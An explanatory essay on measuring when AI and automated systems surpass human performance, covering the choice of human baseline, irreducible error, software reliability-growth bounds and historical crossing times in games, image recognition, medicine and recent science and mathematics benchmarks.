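# How automated systems overtake human performance, field by field

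## What does it mean for a machine to overtake people at a task?

Automated systems now transcribe speech, spot scratches on assembly lines, read X-rays, drive cars and answer examination questions, all of which only people used to do. The systems often start out worse than the people they work beside. Engineers repeatedly find errors and change the system, and in some fields it ends up better than the people. In other fields it never does, or it does so only on a test.

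GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions released in late 2023. At its release, PhD-level experts scored 65% and the best AI model scored 39%, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of comparisons between AI systems and experts. The leading models passed the experts within roughly a year.

A *crossing* is the point at which a system's measured performance on a stated task passes a stated human baseline. A *human baseline* is the measured performance of a named group of people under stated conditions. GPQA arguably had two baselines from the start, because the experts' score rises to 74% if one discounts the mistakes they later recognised. A model scoring 70% would have passed the lower baseline but not the higher one.

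People differ in how well they perform a task, often by a lot. The *human range* is the span from a beginner's performance to that of the best person at the task. A system's *trajectory* is its performance over time relative to a human baseline. A system may move along its trajectory because of a better method, more computing power, or the *correction loop*, the repeated cycle of detecting an error, finding its cause, changing the system and checking the change. Detecting an error requires *ground truth*, a record of the right answer or the actual outcome.

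Most published cases of a machine overtaking people were measured on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. *Field evidence* comes from measuring a system as it does the real work, and the results can differ from those on the benchmark. In *AI Versus Human-Level Performance*, Andrew Ng, who has built commercial systems for speech recognition and factory inspection, gives the example of an X-ray system that outperforms radiologists on a test set. He writes that hospital administrators also care about safety, bias and performance on rare conditions, so the test result alone doesn't settle whether they should use the system.

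### Which people?

In an invented example, a system checks customs declarations and gets 3% of them wrong. A novice gets 6% wrong, an average professional 4%, the best professional 2%, and a panel of professionals who confer on each declaration 1%. If the system's error rate halves every two years (a pace chosen for easy arithmetic), it will be 3 × 2^(−*t*/2) percent *t* years from now.

| Human baseline | Error rate | When the system crosses it |
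|---|---|---|
| Novice | 6% | 2 years ago |
| Average professional | 4% | 10 months ago |
| Best professional | 2% | 1 year 2 months from now |
| Panel | 1% | 3 years 2 months from now |

Every row describes the same machine, yet someone could truthfully date the crossing anywhere in a span of more than five years, depending on which people it is compared with. A vendor has an obvious reason to quote the date for the average professional, and a sceptic to quote the date for the panel.

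The difference between a person and a group of people is large in real comparisons too. ARC-AGI is a series of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. *H-ARC* (2024) reports that when about ten people recruited online tried each puzzle in the original set, 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person. With a thousand people per puzzle, the figure would presumably have been higher still. The evaluation sets of the next version, described in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), include only tasks that at least two people had solved, which makes the group baseline 100% by construction. Margondai and colleagues give a success rate of 62% over 13,405 recorded individual attempts at these tasks. A system that solved 80% of them would be well above the individual success rate but well below a "human" baseline set by the group.

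### Four more choices that move the date

Whether a system has overtaken people can depend on whether we compare average or worst-case performance. Suppose that in a thousand cases a doctor makes 40 errors, one of them fatal, and a system makes 30, three of them fatal. The system makes fewer errors but causes three times as many deaths. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this pattern, in which most failures are benign and some are catastrophic, as common among AI agents (systems that take actions, such as editing files or placing orders).

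Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. For one measure, they ran each task several times and computed (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds at half its tasks and always fails at the rest scores 1, while one that succeeds half the time at every task scores 0. Both are 50% accurate, but a user can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, whereas the second may fail at any task.

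The required success rate also affects an AI system's *time horizon*, which is the length of task it can complete at that rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Raising the requirement from 50% to 80% cuts the horizon to roughly a quarter, according to an analysis by Toby Ord that Margondai and colleagues cite.

Whether a machine outperforms people can depend on the time and tools each is given. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research-engineering tasks, the best agents of an earlier generation scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. Given 32 hours, the people scored twice as high as the agents. Tools can matter as much as time. In a 2025 study that Margondai and colleagues discuss, an AI system correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. But the physicians were generalists, the cases were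 selected to be extreme, and the researchers did not let the physicians use search engines or consult colleagues. The result shows how generalists perform on such cases when working alone from memory, but it is much weaker evidence of how doctors perform in normal practice.

Sometimes it isn't clear whether the conditions favour the machine or the people. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compares an AI with contestants at the international programming olympiad. The contestants had five hours a day for three problems, while the AI gave a single response per run.

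Accuracy alone may also be the wrong measure. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, that a self-driving car has to identify a hazard quickly as well as correctly, and that a system that fixes a bug in a minute is worth more than one that takes six hours. Counting cost can mean that a machine overtakes people sooner, since a slightly less accurate system at a hundredth of the price may be the better choice. It can also mean that the machine overtakes them later. GDPval, a benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations, led to a popular claim that models do such work about a hundred times faster and cheaper than people. Margondai and colleagues object that this counts only the cost of running the model and leaves out the human work of specifying the task, checking the output and fitting it into the rest of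 the work.

A task is usually one part of a job, and a system that beats a professional at each step can still do worse at the whole job. Suppose a job has ten steps and errors are independent. A system that errs on 3% of steps finishes the job with no uncorrected errors 74% of the time (0.97 to the tenth power), and a professional who errs on 4% does so 66% of the time. But if the professional catches and fixes half of her errors before they do any harm, her effective error rate falls to 2% a step and she finishes with no uncorrected errors 82% of the time, more often than the system. Benchmarks seldom measure this. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Burnell and colleagues state that their cognitive tests do not replace an end-to-end trial in the setting where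 the system will be used.

### Irreducible error

Some errors are unavoidable. If a speaker mumbles while a lorry is passing, the recording may not contain enough information to settle which word it was, and both people and machines can only guess. Statisticians call the error rate of the best possible guesser the irreducible error, or Bayes error. It is the chance that the most likely answer, given the available information, is wrong, averaged over all cases. If nine cases in ten are clear-cut, and in the tenth the most likely answer is right 80% of the time, the best guesser errs in 20% of that tenth, or 2% of all cases.

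Usually nobody knows these probabilities, so engineers estimate the floor from what good people can do. Ng endorses this use of human performance in *AI Versus Human-Level Performance, Part 2*. In the customs example, the panel's 1% shows that the floor is no higher than 1%, if the panel sees the same information as the system. A doctor who labels an X-ray may also have the result of a biopsy, and a system that gets only the image then has a higher floor than the doctor. The floor is irreducible only for a given set of information, so a new sensor or an extra test can lower it, but better reasoning about the same data cannot.

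An apparent floor may also be a fault in the ground truth. Ng describes inspectors who judge whether a phone is scratched. They all ignore scratches under 1 mm and reject those over 3 mm, but they disagree about those in between. If a second inspector disagrees with the official labels on one phone in ten, the "human level" is 90%, and a system at 91% has beaten people mainly at predicting the habits of the inspector who labelled the phones. Ng advises agreeing on a cut-off, say 1.5 mm, after which the inspectors and the system both score higher. Academic tests have the same problem. Margondai and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, contain errors in the ground truth, so a system that knew everything would still lose marks on some of them.

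Scores near 100% are therefore easy to misread. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors, while going from 50% to 51% removes only one error in fifty. If the irreducible error is 1% of all cases, going from 97% to 98% halves the removable errors, from 2% of cases to 1%. Safety engineers already think in terms of error rates. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which would be a long string of nines if written as a success rate. Evidence for differences between high scores is also thin. On a 500-question test, 98% and 99% differ by five questions, and a few errors in the answer key could account for the gap. Esposito and Zhang (2026) add in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that once models have mastered the easy questions, only a small number of hard ones still distinguish one model from another.

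### How good are the human baselines?

The human baseline is often not very good, and often there isn't one. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without such estimates or tests, a reader can't tell whether a machine has overtaken people or scored higher by chance. If the customs system and the average professional each took a 500-case test, one would expect about 15 errors from the system and 20 from the professional, a gap that chance alone could easily produce.

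Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed human baselines in AI evaluations. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) summarise their criticisms in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*: small samples, samples of whoever was easy to recruit, people and models answering different sets of questions, and no reporting of uncertainty.

Recent human baselines vary widely in quality. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in experimental research, recruited 24 experts, paid them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and gave them the same computing and time budgets as the AI. At least two experts attempted each task and the better attempt became the baseline, so the baseline is higher than a typical expert's score. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can build AI agents, used two people per task and let both use an AI coding assistant, so its baseline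 measures people with access to AI help. The AI agent still trailed the stronger of the two on most tasks. *Think Fast* (2026) recruited through its researchers' professional networks and collected 733 attempts, of which 67.5% succeeded. It estimated human working times from the successful attempts only, which probably makes people look quicker than they are if the slower ones tended to fail.

Even when a human baseline is carefully built, a summary can mislead by comparing percentages that measure different things. The abstract of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper on the ARC Prize Foundation's interactive puzzle games, compares humans who "can solve 100%" of the games with AI systems that scored below 1% as of March 2026. AI scores have risen steeply since. The foundation had ten members of the public try each game in person, and the human figure means that at least two of the ten finished each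 game. The AI figure is a squared ratio of moves. A system that finishes a level in 100 moves when the reference person needed 10 gets (10/100)², or 1%, for that level. The paper defines the reference person as the upper-median finisher in one place and as the person with the second-best first attempt in another.

Researchers disagree about the remedy, partly because they want baselines for different purposes. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and reporting the percentage of them that a system outperforms. That suits a measure of general ability but is close to useless for deciding whether to replace a radiologist. Romero and colleagues want a scale anchored to the whole world's population. With a base of 10, a question that one person in a hundred could answer is at level 2, and one that one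 in a thousand could answer is at level 3. No one has tested the whole world, so they use a language model to extrapolate from existing human test results, and the model's errors about people become errors in the scale. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) makes a more modest proposal, a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities. Developers would state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had, or explain why there is no human comparison.

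Some weak baselines err against the machine. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined claims that language systems had surpassed people and concluded that the evidence supported neither those claims nor the opposite one.

### The claim to be tested

A common explanation is that machines overtake people because engineers can find a machine's errors, fix them and keep them fixed. Each of these steps can fail separately. Finding an error requires reliable ground truth, fixing it requires some understanding of its cause, and keeping it fixed requires a repair that still works as the system and the cases it handles change. Where all three hold, the machine has an advantage that no profession has, because a corrected program can replace every copy in use, while a doctor who learns from a missed fracture improves only their own work, and only until they retire.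 How much the machine gains each year depends on how quickly engineers can repeat the process and how many errors they remove each time.

Margondai and colleagues write that AI systems' crossings of expert baselines "are not reversed", which fits the claim, although their record covers only 2023 to 2026 and consists mostly of benchmarks. The history of the first ARC puzzles fits it less well. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that making language models larger did little for their scores, and that the real progress came when developers built systems that reason at length before answering. Developers made that progress with a new method rather than by working through a list of wrong answers. If most crossings came about through new methods, correction explains much less than the claim implies.

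## How fast can finding and fixing errors improve a system?

Suppose engineers improve a system only by correcting its errors, without a new method or a faster computer. Researchers understand this case best for ordinary software, where a person wrote every instruction and can rewrite the one that was wrong. A *fault* is a defect that makes a system fail on certain inputs. For example, a payroll program might fail only when it has to work out the age of an employee born on 29 February. The *failure rate* is the number of failures per unit of use, such as an hour, a mile or a decision. *Reliability growth* is the fall in the failure rate as engineers remove faults found during use.

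*A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) calculates the highest failure rate a program can still have after running for a given time. The calculation needs only an estimate of how many faults the program started with, whereas most methods extrapolate from the failures seen so far.

### A worst case for the failure rate

If a fault causes failures at random, λ times an hour on average, the chance that it causes none in *t* hours is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. If engineers remove the fault as soon as it causes its first failure, this is also the chance that it is still there after *t* hours. The fault adds λ failures an hour to the program's failure rate while it remains, so its average contribution at time *t* is λe^(−λt).

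Frequent faults soon contribute almost nothing, because engineers have almost certainly found them, and very rare faults never contribute much. After 1,000 hours, a fault that causes a failure every 100 hours contributes 0.0000005 failures an hour. One that does so every 1,000 hours contributes 0.00037, and one that does so every 10,000 hours contributes 0.00009. To find the worst possible rate, differentiate λe^(−λt) with respect to λ, which gives (1 − λt)e^(−λt). This is zero when λ = 1/t. Putting that value back in gives 1/(et), so no fault can contribute more than 1/(et) on average, however frequent or rare it is. The contributions of *N* faults add up, which gives the bound:

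failure rate after *t* hours ≤ N/(et)

With 100 faults and 1,000 hours of use, the bound is 100/(2.718 × 1,000), or 0.037 failures an hour. With 10,000 hours it is 0.0037. If people doing the same work fail 0.001 times an hour, the bound falls to their rate only after about 36,800 hours, or a little over four years of continuous use. The program may well match them much earlier. But the bound applies to an average over all the possible patterns of failures, so a particular program could still be above it at that point.

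Halving the bound requires doubling total use. If a program runs for the same number of hours every year, the first halving might take one year, the second two years and the third four years. The customs system in the earlier example halved its error rate every two years. Correction alone could guarantee that pace only if the system's total use also doubled every two years.

The bound is proportional to *N*, so underestimating *N* by a factor of three underestimates the time to the crossing by the same factor. Engineers usually estimate *N* from the length of the program. Ladkin's *Taking Software Seriously* (2005) reports that good practice leaves fewer than one defect per thousand lines of delivered code. The software company Praxis measured 0.22 per thousand in a 27,000-line system that advises on landing helicopters on ships. That is about six faults, which gives a bound of 0.0022 failures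 an hour after 1,000 hours. But a measured defect rate leaves out defects nobody has found yet. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* is sceptical of such estimates in general, and quotes a guidance document that excluded predictions from software structure or defect detection rates because the available methods did not give results that deserved confidence.

For a short, carefully written program, the expected number of faults may be well below one. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) extended the theory to the chance that a program survives a further period without failing. If a program probably has no faults, this chance can be high however long the period is.

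### When the assumptions fail

The bound depends on three assumptions: removing one fault leaves the failure rates of the others unchanged, the mix of inputs stays stable, and engineers correct each fault immediately and successfully when it first causes a failure.

Bishop and Bloomfield do not work out what happens when faults interact. Suppose the payroll program crashes on employees born on 29 February before it reaches a second fault, in how it calculates their pensions. Repairing the crash exposes the pension fault, which earlier use had never tested. It probably makes sense to count the pension fault as new from the day of the repair.

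They do analyse a changing mix of inputs. A program might have four modes of use, with 25 of its 100 faults in each, and spend 250 hours in one mode before moving to the next. Its failure rate may jump whenever it enters a new mode, because the earlier hours didn't expose the faults there. Once it has been through all four, the bound in each mode is 25/(e × 250), or about 0.037, the same as after 1,000 hours of mixed use. So a mix that varies in a regular cycle has little effect on the bound over a period much longer than the cycle.

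A lasting *distribution shift* is worse. This is a change in the cases a system meets, so that past performance no longer describes present performance, and it can bring in faults that no amount of earlier use would have revealed. In *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, Chillarege and Bassin (1995) followed faults in a large operating system for two years after its release. They found that the mix of triggers, the conditions that turn a fault into a failure, changed during those years, so customers were evidently not using the system in one stable way.

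A bad repair may replace the old fault with a new one. If engineers introduce the new fault at time *c*, its contribution at time *t* is at most 1/(e(t − c)). For a fault introduced at hour 900, this limit is ten times that of an original fault at hour 1,000, but only about 10% higher at hour 10,000. Bishop and Bloomfield apply the same argument to faults that arrive with new features. The argument helps only if engineers eventually stop adding features, since a program that gains features every month always has some faults in code that has had little use.

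Immediately after a repair, when *t* = *c*, the formula gives no limit. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, stress that a bad fix can make a safety-critical system worse by any amount. The only way they see to gain confidence in the fix is to run the software for a long time without a failure. The long-run bound is therefore little help to someone who needs to know whether the system is safe this week.

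Engineers sometimes cannot find a fault from a single failure, especially in systems that respond to events as they happen. Bishop and Bloomfield allow for this with a factor *d*, the number of failures a fault causes before engineers correct it. The bound becomes Nd/(et). With *d* = 5, the guaranteed crossing in the example moves from 36,800 hours to about 184,000, or 21 years of continuous running.

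The formula describes faults that cause *d* failures *on average*, as when each failure gives engineers a one-in-five chance of finding the cause. If every fault had to cause exactly five failures, the worst case would be higher and the guarantee would take about 254,000 hours. Either way, better logs and diagnostic tools can bring a crossing forward by years without anyone writing a better program.

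### How well the bound matched real programs

Bishop and Bloomfield compared the bound with several sets of data. The cleanest came from an experiment in which researchers ran three versions of a program side by side and corrected a fault whenever the outputs disagreed. The mix of inputs was known and stable, and the versions contained 31 distinct faults between them. Most of the times to failure were longer than the bound required. One was far shorter because a correction had introduced a new fault, but this hardly affected later reliability growth.

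Two older industrial data sets fitted the bound less closely. The time between failures varied widely, even when averaged over ten failures at a time, and sometimes fell below the bound but later agreed with it reasonably well. A set of telephone switches did better than the bound for long periods, at times by more than a factor of ten. Their reliability then dropped after extensive use, apparently because new sites had configurations that activated new faults.

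These results support the shape of the bound more than its use as a forecast. Bishop and Bloomfield set *N* to the number of known faults in the experiment, and assumed it was one and a half times the known number for the industrial systems. An engineer would have neither figure at release. Much of the data also came from widely used industrial products, for which Bishop and Bloomfield acknowledge the assumptions are most likely to hold.

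### Why rare faults slow improvement

The bound is often pessimistic because it assumes that every fault has the worst possible failure rate. In the experiment reported in *Software reliability*, which ran programs repeatedly on independently generated inputs, the failure rates of individual errors varied widely. The logarithm of the overall failure rate fell almost in a straight line with the number of errors corrected. Each correction therefore removed roughly the same proportion of the remaining failures, so later corrections achieved much less in absolute terms.

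Bishop and Bloomfield model the variation with a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves with a shape α and a scale β. When α is large, the faults are nearly identical. When it is small, a few faults cause failures often and most do so very rarely. The expected failure rate after *t* hours is

Nαβ/(1 + βt)^(α+1)

and the starting rate is Nαβ. The table applies this to 100 faults that together cause one failure an hour at the start.

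| Hours of use | Identical faults | Moderate variation (α = 1) | Wide variation (α = 0.1) | The bound, N/(et) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.072 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.000045 | 0.0083 | 0.0062 | 0.037 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.000098 | 0.00050 | 0.0037 |

The program with widely varying faults improves fastest at first. In 100 hours its engineers remove about 21 faults, which caused 93% of the failures. After 10,000 hours about 50 faults remain, each causing failures so rarely that the engineers may wait years to see one. If people fail 0.001 times an hour, the program with identical faults becomes more reliable than people after about 690 hours, the one with moderate variation after 3,060, and the one with wide variation after 5,330. All three do so well within the guaranteed 36,800 hours.

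This comparison holds the starting failure rate fixed. If we know only the number of faults, the worst case is the opposite one, in which every fault has a failure rate of exactly 1/t. Measuring the starting rate rules out some of those bad cases. For the telephone switches, Bishop and Bloomfield combined this measurement with the estimated number of faults and predicted, to within a factor of three, the improvement from about one failure a day to about one a year.

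A separate part of their analysis covers the extreme case of infinitely many, infinitely small faults, where correction achieves nothing. Dividing a total of one failure an hour equally among more and more faults shows why. With 100 faults, the failure rate after 1,000 hours is 0.000045 an hour, as in the table. With 10,000 faults it is 0.90. With a million it is 0.999, even though engineers have corrected nearly a thousand faults.

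Real software is somewhere in between, and the best-known evidence comes from IBM. In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (*IBM Journal of Research and Development*, Volume 28, 1984), Edward Adams analysed design errors that customers reported from 1975 to 1980. According to Littlewood and Strigini, about a third of the faults in the large systems he studied caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Ladkin gives the same rate, expressed as once in 60,000 months, but applies it to a third of customers' reports rather than a third of the faults.

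Ladkin infers that testing can find only the faults behind two-thirds of a program's failures, with rare faults causing the rest. That would make sense if every report were a separate failure. But if the third is a share of the *faults*, the rare ones cause far less than a third of the failures, because each one so rarely causes any. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance came from fixing a relatively small number of frequent defects, found early in a program's life. He thought that once a program had hundreds of months of use, a typical user would do better to wait for a problem than to install fixes for most newly found defects, because the fixes could introduce new errors.

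One plausible reason failure rates vary so much is that a program repeatedly chooses between branches, and the chance of reaching a given instruction is the product of the chances at each choice. Products of many varying factors tend towards a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm follows a bell curve. Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, tested this on a program of over 10,000 lines that the European Space Agency used for antenna design. The log-normal curve fitted reasonably well, though less so at the extremes.

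They also cite estimates of the spread in failure rates for IBM and Stratus operating systems. A typical value for the IBM products, σ = 3.3 on a natural-log scale, implies that about a third of the faults had failure rates either more than 27 times the median or less than 1/27 of it. If the distribution is log-normal, the bound becomes N/(√(2π)σt). With σ = 3, the guaranteed crossing in the example comes at about 13,300 hours instead of 36,800.

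### Duane's law

Engineers often describe reliability growth with a power law, which J. T. Duane proposed in 1964 after studying the development of mechanical and electrical equipment. He plotted the total number of failures divided by total operating time against operating time, with both axes logarithmic, and the points fell close to a straight line. In symbols, the average failure rate up to time *t* is

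Kt^(−a)

where *K* sets the starting level and *a* the speed of improvement. The current failure rate is (1 − a)Kt^(−a), somewhat lower than the average because the average includes the bad early days. If *a* is 0.5, engineers need four times as much use to halve the failure rate. If it is 0.3, they need about ten times as much.

Littlewood and Strigini give an example of this slow improvement in software. After 40 failures, a command and control system under test had run for 6,380 units of time, and its estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures, it had run for 74,364 units and the estimate had risen to 1,054. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the system less than four times as reliable, which corresponds to an *a* of about 0.53. At that rate, cutting the failure rate to a tenth would take nearly 80 times as much testing.

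Duane's law can't hold forever in a program that starts with *N* faults and gains no new ones, if engineers remove each fault the first time it causes a failure. Such a program can fail at most *N* times, whereas the total number of failures under Duane's law, Kt^(1−a), grows without limit when *a* is below 1. So either the failure rate eventually falls faster than the law predicts, or new faults keep arriving. A power law fitted to the first year and extended for twenty may therefore be too pessimistic for a finished product, though it may be more accurate for one that keeps gaining features.

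No single formula deserves much trust. Miller (1991), in *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability*, reports that if a program's pattern of use is stable and random, and repairs are immediate and perfect, its expected failure rate falls ever more slowly. Almost any smooth curve with this shape can arise from some mixture of faults. Duane's curve is one of them, and there is no theoretical reason to choose it in advance over the others. Adams used a power law for his IBM data, but a later analysis cited by Bishop and Bloomfield found that a log-normal model fitted the same data better. Littlewood and Strigini recommend running several models on a product's own failure record and checking which have predicted well so far. This method works only while future use resembles past use.

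### One correction, many copies

The *t* hours of use in the bound can be spread across many machines. If a thousand units run the same program, report their failures to the same engineers and receive every fix, *t* is their combined hours of use. Together they accumulate the 36,800 hours in the example in about 37 hours.

Adams's data would have been almost impossible to collect without many customers running the same program. A single customer would probably never encounter a fault that causes an error once in 5,000 years of use, but if 5,000 customers run the program continuously, one of them encounters it every year on average. The aviation target is one catastrophic failure per billion hours. With 100 faults, any of which could be catastrophic, the bound guarantees that target after 37 billion hours of use, which would take one machine over four million years but a million machines a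 little over four years.

Suppose, unrealistically, that a thousand people each begin with 100 bad habits and permanently drop a habit the first time it causes an error. If they learn only from their own mistakes, the bound after each has worked 1,000 hours is 0.037 errors an hour per person. For a thousand machines with pooled experience, it is 0.000037 per machine. The thousandfold difference comes entirely from sharing corrections, since the machines learn no more from any single failure than the people do.

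People share what they learn through training, case reports and checklists, so the advantage is smaller in practice. A person may also draw a general lesson from one mistake and avoid several others, while a programmer's correction may fix only one line of code. But a profession has to teach each lesson again to every new member, and some of them will forget it.

The machines' advantage also depends on how quickly engineers can repair faults. If a repair takes two weeks, a thousand units run for 336,000 hours with the fault, about nine times the total the example needs for its guaranteed crossing. Once there are many units, adding more therefore does little to speed up improvement unless engineers also diagnose, test and distribute repairs faster. Sites also differ, as the telephone switches showed, so a thousand units doing the same narrow job may reveal fewer faults than a hundred in varied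 conditions. Identical units can also fail together. If the payroll program also mishandled the *date* 29 February, every copy would fail on the same day, before engineers could learn of the fault from one copy and repair the others.

### What changes when the system is a learned model

Many of the systems that now compete with people are learned models, whose behaviour comes from numerical parameters that a training procedure adjusts on examples. These models do not have faults in the sense that the bound requires. Suppose a model that reads X-rays misses 4% of fractures in children. No line of code is faulty, so one could count a single fault (the model is bad at children's fractures) or a separate fault for every image it would misread. *N* could therefore be 1 or many billions.

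If every misread image counts as a separate fault, the model comes close to the extreme case of infinitely many tiny faults. Hospitals almost never produce the same image twice, so teaching the model the right answer for one image, and nothing else, would barely change its future failure rate. Correction works only because training generalises. A few hundred labelled images of children's fractures may improve the model's answers on thousands of images it has never seen, which is far more than an ordinary software repair usually achieves.

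But the same generalisation means that a correction can damage answers that used to be right. Suppose a model errs on 2% of cases and engineers retrain it on its mistakes. If the new version corrects half of the old errors but errs on 1% of the cases that the old version handled correctly, its error rate is 1% + 0.98%, or 1.98%, which is almost no improvement. If the retraining had spoiled only 0.1% of the correct answers, the error rate would have fallen to 1.1%. A good repair to ordinary software often leaves the rest of the program untouched, but engineers correct a learned model by adjusting parameters that many different answers share, so fixing one error normally affects others.

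An AI agent's results can vary from run to run, so one successful run after a correction is weak evidence that the correction worked. An agent that used to fail one time in ten would have had a 90% chance of succeeding on that run without the correction.

Retraining also makes it harder to say what caused an improvement. A new version often combines corrections of known errors with more data, more computing power and a changed training method, so a better score doesn't show how much the corrections helped. To measure their effect, developers would have to train two versions that differ only in whether they include the corrected examples, and compare both on new cases.

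Pooling errors still helps, because a developer can collect them from every copy of a model and then replace every copy with a better model. But there is no count of faults from which to calculate the latest date by which the model would overtake human performance. After every change, developers have to measure the failure rate again, both on the cases they meant to fix and on the cases the model already got right.

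## How long have machines taken to pass through the human range?

The research group AI Impacts argues that the range of human abilities is substantial. People who expect machines to overtake experts quickly sometimes argue that the range is narrow, so a machine that reaches the bottom should reach the top soon afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, defends a version of this view, according to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*. The group's researchers have tried to date when machines entered and left the human range on individual tasks.

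### Games

Chess has the clearest measure, the Elo rating. The gap between two players' ratings predicts the share of points the stronger one will take, which is about 91% for a lead of 400. A beginner is rated around 800, an average player 1500 and a professional 2200, and the highest rating any person had reached by 2020 was 2882. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) rates a 1957 program at about 800. In 2006, when the best human rating was 2851, a program called Rybka reached 2902, so machines took 49 years to go from beginner level to above the best human.

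Both dates for chess, 1957 and 2006, are open to argument. The 1957 rating comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts could not find. The span would be 40 years instead of 49 if it ended in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating.

On these figures, programs gained about 43 points a year as they passed through the human range. From 2006 to July 2020, the best program's rating rose by about 47 points a year, to 3558. Machine and human ratings come from different lists and may not be strictly comparable, but the record shows no sign that progress sped up or stalled around the human level.

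Draughts programs took about 38 years to cross the human range, from around 1956 to 1994, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020). *AI Performance on Human Tasks* gives 18 years for limit poker, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, from a better-than-average program in 1997 to an unbeatable one in 2015.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that Go programs were probably better than beginners by 1987, although the early ratings are informed guesses. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, so crossing the human range took more than 30 years. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes a much faster rise, in which Go programs went from worse than heavily handicapped children to better than anyone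 in twenty years, and from never having won a professional game to beating a world champion in six months.

StarCraft is a video game in which players build and command armies in real time. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, judges that machines played at beginner level when the game was released in 1998, based on private conversations with people who write programs for it. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional 5–0 in December 2018. Machines therefore took about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level, which is still below the top of the human range.

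Many observers thought AlphaStar had won by controlling the game faster and more accurately than any person could. Korzekwa (2019) mostly agreed in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. DeepMind then limited a later version to 22 actions every five seconds and made it move its view around the map as people do. Gamepressure's *AI Among Top StarCraft 2 Players* reports that this version still outperformed 99.8% of players.

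### Images

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In its best-known test, a program names up to five of 1,000 possible categories for each picture and is right if one of them matches the label. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five untrained people tried the task, and their median error rate was 19%. The best available error rate for a trained person was 5.1%. A neural network called AlexNet reached an error rate of 15.3% in 2012, and a network with many more layers reached 4.5% in 2015. Machines therefore took three years to pass from untrained to trained human level.

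The upper baseline comes from a single annotator who labelled 1,500 pictures. The margin of error on a sample that size is about one percentage point either way, which is larger than the gap between the annotator and the 2015 network. The time machines took also depends heavily on where the human range is taken to begin and end. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* counts twice the human error rate as beginner level and half of it as superhuman, and by that definition machines passed through the range between 2013 and 2017.

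Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye caused by high blood sugar. Researchers score programs that detect it on sensitivity, the share of diseased cases they flag, and specificity, the share of healthy cases they clear. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (Johnson, 2018) uses 82% sensitivity and 95% specificity as the averages for eye specialists. The earliest program Johnson found, from 1996, scored 88.4% and 83.5%. A Google program matched eight specialists in late 2016, with 97.5% and 93.4% at one of its settings. Johnson describes this as about ten years from just below expert level to expert level, but the dates she gives are twenty years apart.

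Progress between those dates was uneven. Adding sensitivity and specificity gives a crude single score of 177 for the specialists and 172 for the 1996 program. Programs from 2007, 2013 and early 2016 scored 163, 156 and 166, all worse than the first one. Google's program scored 191 later that year. The teams tested on different sets of images, so the apparent decline may mean little. But anyone following these scores in 2015 would have had little reason to expect a program to overtake the specialists the next year.

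### Crossings since 2023

On GPQA, the set of graduate science questions, Margondai and colleagues report that the best model's score rose from 39% in late 2023 to 87.7% in December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3. The later score exceeds both the experts' 65% and their adjusted 74%, so the choice of baseline here makes little difference to the date when models overtook the experts.

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six new problems each year, worth 42 points in all, for contestants under 20. In 2024 two DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 points, the standard of a silver medal. Experts first translated the problems into a formal language for them, and the systems then computed for days. A year later DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think worked from the ordinary wording, kept to the contestants' time limit and scored 35, the threshold for gold. Five contestants scored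 a perfect 42 that year.

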